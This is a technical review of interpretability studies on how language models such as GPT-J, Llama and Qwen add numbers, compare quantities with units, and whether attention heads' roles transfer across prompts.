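It must then turn that helix into logits. In a simplified version, each dial adds a wave to the scores of all possible answers, with a peak at the correct position. For a candidate *c*, the total is

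$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{T}\cos\frac{2\pi\,(c-65)}{T}$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 66 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 67 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The right answer, 65, scores highest, but 75 and 55 score almost as high. The neighbouring numbers 66 and 67 score much lower. With these four waves alone, 165 would score the same as 65, so a real model also needs the straight line or a longer wave to separate them.

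GPT-J makes the mistakes we would expect from this version. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected forgotten carries as the explanation for the answers that were 10 too low, because those errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They think the fault arises when the model turns the helix into an answer.

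Dials may also protect the model from small errors. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a slight error changes the answer, whereas the period-2 dial puts them on opposite sides.

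### Where GPT-J turns the dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the procedure through GPT-J's components. Twenty of its 448 heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of these, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and bring their helices to the end of the prompt. Five late heads carry the helix of the sum from the MLPs to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both jobs and may help build the sum.

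At the end of the prompt, the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix of the sum. Later MLPs mostly turn that helix into logits. The researchers also examined about 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, which were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When they replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of linear and periodic terms in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

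The researchers showed the two helices going in and the helix of the sum coming out, but they didn't find the central step, the multiplication of sines and cosines in between. Even one-layer models sometimes add by a different method, the Pizza algorithm, so the rotation is a plausible but unconfirmed guess.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three at addition. A helix fits its representations of individual numbers well, but the helix of the sum had less effect on its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

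### A rough size and an exact last digit

Slow waves, which have long periods, can represent roughly how large an answer is, while fast waves can represent its last digit. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested whether GPT-2 XL uses waves this way after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. In one of their examples, 15 + 93, the slow waves favour numbers around 108, and the fast waves favour those that are even or end in 8.

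They removed slow or fast waves from what the attention layers and MLPs write and measured accuracy, which was 99.7% in the intact model.

| Layers altered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves from the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so it still got the last digit right. Without fast waves from attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly supplies the last digit.

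This gives attention heads a larger role than in GPT-J, where the MLPs do nearly all the calculation. Differences between the models and their training may explain this. But the experiment also altered only what each layer writes, so it can't show where the information was first computed. The late heads in GPT-J pass on the sum's helix from earlier MLPs, and similar heads in GPT-2 XL could write the last digit without computing it.

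The model probably learned the waves from ordinary text. The small version of GPT-2 reached 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, and 100% when its number vectors were copied from an already trained model and kept fixed.

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes 36 + 59 and found a similar combination of rough and exact paths. The analysis used features instead of whole heads or neurons. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

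The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside written sums. It is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which does not match the paths they had traced.

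Some networks use simpler procedures. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts Claude's mixture of lookup tables and estimates with the digit-by-digit algorithms of small models trained only for arithmetic. Training on all kinds of text may favour parts that a model can reuse in citations and tables as well as in sums.

### One mechanism at two levels

A neuron can fit both of the main accounts, though the papers present them as rivals. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier features only a partial view of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm.

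Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 dial of the sum and is active only when the hand points near 8. Someone who plots its activity will label it "result ends in 8". Another neuron reads the period-100 dial and is active only when the wave is at least half its maximum, which covers about a third of the cycle, or about 33 numbers. Its label will be a range, such as "result from 150 to 180". A pure wave would also make it active from 50 to 80, so a neuron that is active in only one range must also use the number's overall size, which the straight line in the helix provides.

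On this reading, the helix describes how the model represents the numbers, and the rules describe what individual neurons read from that representation. The knock-out experiments fit either account, since removing neurons that read the helix would reduce accuracy on the same sums. The explanations of errors are also compatible. In Llama 3 8B, errors occur when the rules give the right answer too little support, and in GPT-J, they seem to arise when the model converts the helix into an answer.

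*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a link. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle and might have added directly modulo 12. When the researchers copied the relevant information from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model never output a month, and it output the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting some in which the number was 100 too high.

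The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, help with months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. They form groups, and each group computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron in the period-2 group could also be described as following a rule about odd and even results. So in at least one model, a small set of neurons with simple individual patterns also carries out the computation that the helix account describes. However, to change the model's answers through the waves alone, the researchers had to make them ten times stronger than normal. Feucht and colleagues say the waves alone may not be enough to override the model's later processing.

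Part of the disagreement remains. An algorithm in the full sense would use one operation, the rotation, for every pair of numbers. A bag of heuristics could use the same dials but learn a separate rule for each combination of positions. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 seems to be one such rule. The period-10 dial has only 100 combinations, and a complete table of them gives exactly the same answers as a rotation. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart by measuring accuracy or the shape of the number vectors. They would have to isolate the step that combines the two numbers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not do.

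The best evidence for the two accounts also comes from different models. The neuron rules are clearest in the Llama 3 models, where the helix of the sum is weakest. GPT-J, which shows the helix most clearly, got only 23% of additions right in the study of rules but 80.5% in the helix study, where the numbers were smaller and the prompt included an instruction to output only a number. A single model might use both methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the phrase "bag of heuristics" to comparisons of measurements and notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist.

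The evidence now favours a combined description, in which many neurons with simple patterns read and write numbers in a shared, wave-like form. It does not yet show that they all carry out one general operation.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If the neuron rules are a general mechanism for arithmetic, they should also apply when the same sum appears in another form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. The form affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

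The researchers listed the most important neurons for each of the three forms and checked which neurons appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest when each list had about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When the shared set was large enough, keeping only those neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons severely damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so different forms could still rely on different heads to deliver the numbers.

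Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved in one form but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures arise because the same circuit is in a different state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

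That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. The copied neurons are in late layers, and many of them directly raise the logit of the answer. Their activity in the successful run already promotes the right number, so copying it could fix the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. The result shows that these neurons can control the answer in every form, but not why they failed to produce the right one on their own.

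The labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. A neuron can have several labels, and a measure that gives credit for partial agreement averaged 0.75 out of 1 between pairs of forms. So the neurons usually keep a related role, but a one-line rule based on the symbolic form may be wrong for the same neuron in a word problem.

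For addition written in symbols, nearly four fifths of the labels described the result, such as its range or last digit, and most of the rest described one or both of the numbers being added. A neuron can respond to the result only if it or an earlier part of the model has combined the two numbers, at least roughly. The rules therefore better describe how the model narrows down an answer than how it adds.

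### Sums written digit by digit

In all these experiments, the model produced its whole answer as one token. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B writes its answers one digit at a time from the left, so it needs to know the carry from columns it hasn't written yet.

Take their example, 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. The amount that flows into the hundreds column is

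$$\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51$$

Rounding 1.51 down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. The school method works from right to left and never needs such a quantity. But the model's vectors in the final layer change smoothly with this quantity, as if the model estimated it and then rounded down.

A small error in the estimate does no harm at 1.51, but at 0.98 it could easily push the estimate past 1 and make the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors did concentrate near such thresholds and usually changed a digit by one. In GPT-J, which uses whole numbers as tokens, the typical error was 10. The way a model divides numbers into tokens therefore affects both its mistakes and how those mistakes should be explained, as Nikankin and colleagues had warned.

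When the model made a mistake, its vectors often still contained the correct information. The researchers could correct many wrong digits by reading the column total and the estimated carry from these vectors and checking them against each other. Most of their analysis concerns the final layer, so it shows what the model has computed about the carry but not which heads and neurons computed it.

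## Comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m

Most of the research on addition started with the parts of a model and tried to work out what rules they follow, but Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues started with the task. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, they asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", listed several ways a model might reach its answer, and tested which one best predicted what the models did. They studied seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and did not try to find the heads or neurons responsible.

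### How close a comparison is

The larger number doesn't always belong to the larger quantity: 110 is more than 1.2, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues measure how close two quantities are with a "Quantity Margin". If the quantities have numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and units *u*₁ and *u*₂, the margin is

$$M=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s(u_1)-\log s(u_2))$$

Here *s*(*u*) is the size of the unit *u* in terms of a base unit, such as the metre, and the logarithms are base 10. The first quantity is larger than the second if *M* is positive and smaller if *M* is negative.

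In the example, log 110 is about 2.04 and log 1.2 is about 0.08. A centimetre is 10⁻² metres, so the units contribute −2. The margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. A margin of 1 would mean that the first quantity was ten times the second.

To measure accuracy, the researchers sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 bins by margin, with narrower bins near zero. They used five unit settings: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass. In every model and setting, accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger and fell as the margin approached zero. One set of results shows the pattern:

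| Size of margin | Ratio of larger to smaller | Accuracy when the first is larger | Accuracy when the second is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 75% | 79% |

The wording of the question and the form of the units affected accuracy, but the fall near zero remained, even when the models answered with a label, A or B, instead of writing out the quantity. When the researchers reversed the order of the two quantities, Qwen3-4B still chose the same one 93.9% of the time, so a preference for the first or second position explains few of its errors.

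### Conversion or separate cues

A model might convert both quantities to a common scale, such as meters, and compare 1.10 m with 1.20 m. If the conversion were slightly imprecise, the model would make mistakes when the quantities were close.

Alternatively, the model might add up separate cues from the numbers and the units. Both cues favour 500 m over 3 cm, but for 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers favour the first quantity and the units favour the second. When two metric lengths with different units are nearly equal, the cues always conflict, because the length with the larger unit must have the smaller number. A model that relied on these cues would also make most of its mistakes near the boundary, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

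Finding a common scale inside the model wouldn't show that the model uses it to compare quantities. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50% to 70% of these questions correctly, though they made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors identified the larger number more than 90% of the time.

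Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar gap for quantities with units. Two models represented distances from 1 metre to 1,000 kilometres roughly on a logarithmic scale, even though the distances were given in different units. But the models did no better than chance when asked to compare distances. A model can therefore contain information about size on a common scale without using it to answer.

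### Predicting the model's preference

Sasaki and colleagues used regression to compare the explanations. They measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other as the first answer's average log-probability per token minus the second's. They then fitted formulas that predicted this preference from different sets of inputs, using 20,000 comparisons to fit each formula and 5,000 new ones to test it.

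The score is the share of the variance in the model's preference that a formula explains. If *m* is the actual preference, *m̂* the prediction and *m̄* the average preference, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(m-\hat m)^2}{\sum(m-\bar m)^2}$$

A perfect formula scores 1. A formula that does only as well as always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

One formula used only the true margin. Another used two signed cues, one for which number is larger and one for which unit is larger. Neither cue records how much larger, so this formula predicts the same preference between 110 cm and 1.2 m as between 9,000 cm and 1.2 m, even though 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 9,000 cm is longer.

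When the base version of Qwen3-4B compared metric lengths, the true margin explained 0.690 of the variance over all comparisons, and the signed cues explained 0.817. For comparisons with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, the true margin explained 0.022 and the signed cues explained 0.763.

The figures near the boundary, where the quantities are nearly equal, are better evidence because the two explanations predict different results there. In most other comparisons, the quantity with the larger margin also has the stronger cues in its favour, so either formula can fit well. Near the boundary, the signed cues predicted most of the model's preference. They should have predicted little of it if the model converted the units with small random errors, because its preference would then be weak or erratic.

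The margin's own low score is less informative, because the margin hardly varies so close to zero and a straight line fitted to all the comparisons can't capture a sudden change there. A model that converted units exactly might produce such a change by strongly preferring the right answer however close the quantities were.

The researchers checked this by putting the inputs through an S-shaped curve. Over all comparisons, the margin then scored 0.827, slightly better than the 0.816 for the number and unit differences. But near the boundary it scored only 0.091, compared with 0.731 for the differences. A small neural network raised the margin's score near the boundary to 0.356, still well below the 0.736 for the differences. The differences therefore keep their lead near the boundary whichever type of formula is used, but not their lead over all comparisons.

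Part of the 0.763 may come from pairs with the same unit, for which the number cue always gives the right answer. But near the boundary, the number cue alone scored −0.195 and the unit cue alone scored −0.503, so the prediction needs both cues.

Models might also respond to a number's digits as well as its value. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that when six models judged how similar two numbers were, their judgments reflected similarity in both digit strings and values. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried replacing the number difference in their formulas with differences in the first digit and in the number of digits. Near the boundary, the best of these formulas scored 0.186. The corresponding formula with number differences, which recorded whether each difference passed certain thresholds, scored 0.749.

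The advantage of signed cues also appeared in three of the other four unit settings:

| Unit setting | All: true margin | All: signed cues | Near boundary: true margin | Near boundary: signed cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.690 | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.763 |
| Imperial length | 0.647 | 0.810 | 0.021 | 0.710 |
| Metric mass | 0.512 | 0.724 | 0.016 | 0.723 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.675 | 0.785 | 0.010 | 0.635 |
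| Metric and imperial length | 0.777 | 0.703 | −0.057 | −0.060 |

The signed cues failed when lengths mixed metric and imperial units. One possible reason is that the sign is the same for a yard and a metre, which are nearly the same length, as for a millimetre and a kilometre. Cues with thresholds, which roughly indicate the size of each difference, did better here. They explained 0.851 of the variation over all comparisons but only 0.303 near the boundary.

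### Changing the cues inside the model

A formula can predict a model's preference without matching how the model computes it. The researchers therefore also intervened in the model with distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

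The method learns a rotation of an internal vector, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from another prompt, and rotates the result back, so the part it replaces doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Training adjusts the rotation until the model's answers after the replacement match those that a hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of new replacements that produce the predicted answer.

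Suppose the original question compares 110 cm with 1.2 m. The researchers might copy the number difference of 2.48 from "900 m or 3 m" and the unit difference of −1 from "7 mm or 2 cm". These add up to 1.48, so the model should now answer "110 cm" instead of "1.2 m".

They compared this hypothesis with three others, using the same original questions, predicted answers and total number of replaced coordinates for all four. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, averaged over three layers.

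| What the replaced parts should represent | Predicted answers produced |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Number difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Each number and each unit separately | 77.7% |

Using a random rotation or exchanging the two copied parts gave a score close to the 50% expected by chance, so the learned parts matter.

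The third hypothesis is that the supposed unit difference is just a record of the two units. Geiger and colleagues had similarly found that a part that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", actually contained the identities of the two words. The lower score for separate units suggests that this is not the whole explanation here.

But a high score doesn't prove that a model uses the proposed variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that can use any nonlinear transformation can match any model to any algorithm. Limiting the search to rotations makes the test stricter, but false matches are still possible.

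Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how such a match can arise. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a variable that records whether a sum needs a carry. They didn't find one with a rotation, but they did with a slightly more flexible transformation. Replacing the variable's value often changed the model's answer as expected. Removing the carry from 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

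The search linked one direction, which distinguishes sums with a carry, to another that shifts the answer by ten, though the model doesn't seem to connect them in normal use. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also create false links. The 89.1% is therefore weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the other hypotheses is better evidence because the search had the same number of coordinates for each. Some hypotheses may still be easier to fit than others.

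The interventions also don't show that the model uses rough cues. The best hypothesis adds the full number difference to the full unit difference, which gives the exact margin. Its success suggests that the model compares numbers and units separately before combining them, but the evidence for rough cues comes from the regressions.

Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods rank the explanations they tested but don't identify the model's actual computation, which could still be exact. The results also concern answers a model gives immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to write out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly, for instance turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

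### Two definitions of a heuristic

Sasaki and colleagues borrow the phrase "bag of heuristics" from research on arithmetic, but they define a heuristic differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* defines a heuristic by what a neuron responds to, such as results between 150 and 180.

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic relative to the task, as a simple rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one possible pair of quantities. "Choose the quantity with the larger unit" is a heuristic because it picks 1 m over 500 cm. The rule "Choose the first quantity if the margin is positive" is always right, so it doesn't count as one.

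The task-based definition lets researchers compare the correct rule and the heuristics on the same score. It doesn't show where in the model a heuristic is, and there may be no neuron or head that responds to "the first number is larger". The neuron-based definition identifies parts that researchers can remove, but labelling neurons with patterns from a list doesn't test whether an exact procedure would explain the model better.

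Both definitions are also broad. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, Naganna and colleagues could give at least one label to 94% to 100% of the neurons shared between symbols, word problems and code, so a label is easy to obtain. Under the task-based definition, a step in an exact method can count as a heuristic if it would give wrong answers alone. The number difference and the unit difference both qualify, even though their sum, the margin, always gives the right answer.

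A combination of heuristics in this sense can therefore be an exact algorithm. Qwen3-4B appears to do something cruder, because linear formulas for metric lengths predicted its preferences better when they used the signs of the two differences than when they used the exact sizes. The formulas with exact sizes scored 0.712 over all comparisons but only 0.063 near the boundary.

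## Testing whether a head's role carries over to other prompts

If a head's role is to make the rest of a model add, copying its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add there too. Researchers more often test a head by removing it, reading information from it or putting its output back, all on the kind of prompt where they found it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) took heads that did well on those checks and tried to move their supposed computation to another prompt, but none of the heads passed this test.

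### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke's first kind of evidence is necessity, where removing the head damages a behaviour. Suppose a model gets questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" wrong when a certain head is removed. This shows that the model depends on the head to answer them, but not what the head does. It might carry the instruction to add, mark where the times are, or write a constant vector that later layers depend on.

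Decodability means that a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output. This suggests what the head might carry, but the model may never use that information. The question about times contains the word "after", so any head that copies this word would let a classifier tell addition from subtraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a classifier may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech.

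In ablation reversal, researchers remove the head and then restore its normal output at particular tokens in the same prompt. If the model's performance recovers, they learn at which tokens the model needs the head. But they have restored the head's whole output at those tokens, so they don't learn which part of it mattered.

Cross-prompt transfer is a stricter test. Researchers copy the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt and check whether the model now adds. If it does, the output contains an instruction that works outside its original prompt.

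### Three models and five kinds of task

Quirke studied versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Each task had 25 questions in a fixed format and opposing versions, such as the time before and the time after. Factual questions served as a control.

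To find heads for each task, Quirke set the output of one head at a time to zero. Each head's score was the damage to that task minus the largest damage to any other task, and Quirke selected five heads for each combination of model and task. In 13 of the 18 combinations, including the factual questions, removing the five heads clearly harmed their own task more than the others.

Classifiers identified the task from the combined output of the five heads 76% to 93% of the time. But they did at least as well with random heads from the same layers, so their accuracy did not distinguish the selected heads.

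Copying any activation from another prompt can shift a model's scores, so the transfer test needs controls. In the same-computation control, both prompts require the same operation but differ in surface form. In the same-answer control, they have the same answer but require different operations. Quirke counted a transfer as successful only if it had a larger effect than the controls and changed the model's top-ranked answer.

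### Clock times in Qwen

Removing Qwen's five clock-time heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which leaves about 15% of the original probability. A fall of one nat divides a probability by *e*, or about 2.72. On the other tasks, the largest fall was 0.486 nats, which leaves about 62%.

The leading head was L0H0. Restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. L0H0 therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, as one would expect of a head that carries the instruction to add or subtract.

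Suppose the source prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 5:00, and the target prompt asks for the time 3 hours before 5:00. The source answer is 8:00 and the target answer is 2:00. When Quirke copied L0H0's output from addition prompts into matching subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely.

The same-computation control casts doubt on that apparent success. The source answer rose by 1.338 nats in the control, and a change of operation can't explain the rise because both prompts used the same operation. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. L0H0 seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add. It is also in the first layer, where such an instruction was unlikely to be.

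### Results for the other heads

The table lists the single heads that the model needed mainly while reading the prompt. The third column gives the share of the damage repaired by restoring the head at that stage, and the fourth gives the change in the source answer's log-probability after a transfer.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Source answer (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
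| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control had a similar effect |

A head that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt could produce the results that showed no effect. Removing the vector would do damage and restoring it would undo the damage, but swapping it between two prompts would change nothing. Quirke used zero ablation, which removes such a vector, so heads of this kind may explain some of the failures.

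Quirke chose another head, L23H12 in Qwen, for arithmetic, but it turned out to be less specialised. Removing it made 9.2% of arithmetic answers wrong, and restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired all of that damage, so the head acts while the model is answering. But removing it did about as much harm on other prompts, mostly those with clock times.

Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. These covered every model and every task, but the results for heads have no confidence intervals, and the question sets were small.

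### What the failed transfers do not show

The transfers could have failed because the method cannot move any computation, so Quirke tried it on cases where success seemed possible. In Qwen, adding a vector known to carry a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task. The same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite comparison. The tests on heads were of this harder kind, because changing one head's output leaves the word "before" in a clock-time prompt, where every other head can still read it.

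For the second check, Quirke trained a two-layer model three times, from different random starting points, to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact form in the residual stream. In that version, adding a vector for the other operation raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two versions had no compact signal to change, so they don't show whether the method works. The successful test changed the residual stream of a tiny model, so it doesn't show that the method would work on the output of a head in a large one.

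So despite the negative result, these models may still have a movable instruction to add or subtract. It might be in the MLPs, in the residual stream or in several heads together. Quirke looked in Qwen's residual stream, using problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. A classifier could easily tell which operation was in the brackets, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%. In one of the two sets of attempts, the added vector also hardly affected the model.

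### Function vectors

Some heads do carry a task to new prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave models lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a new word. The models had to infer from the examples that they should give the new word's opposite.

To find the heads that carry this information, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact lists and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks, out of 448. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of these heads' average outputs at the last token:

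$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Here *A* is the set of selected heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model made the model perform the task without examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, on questions the models could answer when given ten examples.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
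| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word, but with the vector for opposites it did so 67.7% of the time.

A function vector does more than raise the logits of likely answers. Todd and colleagues built another vector that favoured the same top 100 tokens as the one for opposites, but its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Some vectors can also be combined. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", produced the capital of the last country 60% of the time. GPT-J scored 32% when given ten examples of that task instead. The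 same arithmetic failed for translation into French, scoring 6% against 45% with ten examples.

Function vectors show that a computation can carry over from one prompt to another, but they are sums of many heads' outputs, so they don't show that any one of those heads performs the whole task.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that the vectors also depend on the format of the examples. Vectors for the same task from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts pointed in almost unrelated directions. The researchers took vectors for the task of giving opposites from different kinds of examples and added each to a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, the vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples favoured the beginnings of French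 words instead, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for prompts involving the same concept, whatever their format. Vectors built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, though on other tasks they usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format. The two methods chose largely different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, their top-100 lists shared only six. Testing with one format could therefore make a head seem to represent a concept in general when its output also depends on the question's format.

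Function vectors don't work in every model either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 models, researchers could not get them to transfer a task to prompts without examples.

### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

A transfer can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied edits that change an activation along only one direction. Such an edit can activate a normally inactive pathway and so make the model behave as if a piece of information had changed.

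Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs the number it receives. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the number to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and researchers want the network to behave as if it were 5. They can do this by copying the third unit from a run on 5. Copying only the first or only the second unit leaves the output at 1. But they can also copy the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. The sum of these units is 1 in the original run and 5 in the source run, so the edit adds 2 to each, changing the three units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit works without changing the unit that carries the number, because it uses the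 difference in the first unit to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which Sasaki and colleagues applied to quantities, to look for a direction that records which name comes first. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and that layer's MLP, although earlier work had found no important role for this MLP. The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on later layers.

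| What they patched | Whole | One direction | Same direction, disconnected part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The figures show how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A figure above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The "disconnected part" of the residual stream is the part that the name movers' queries cannot read.

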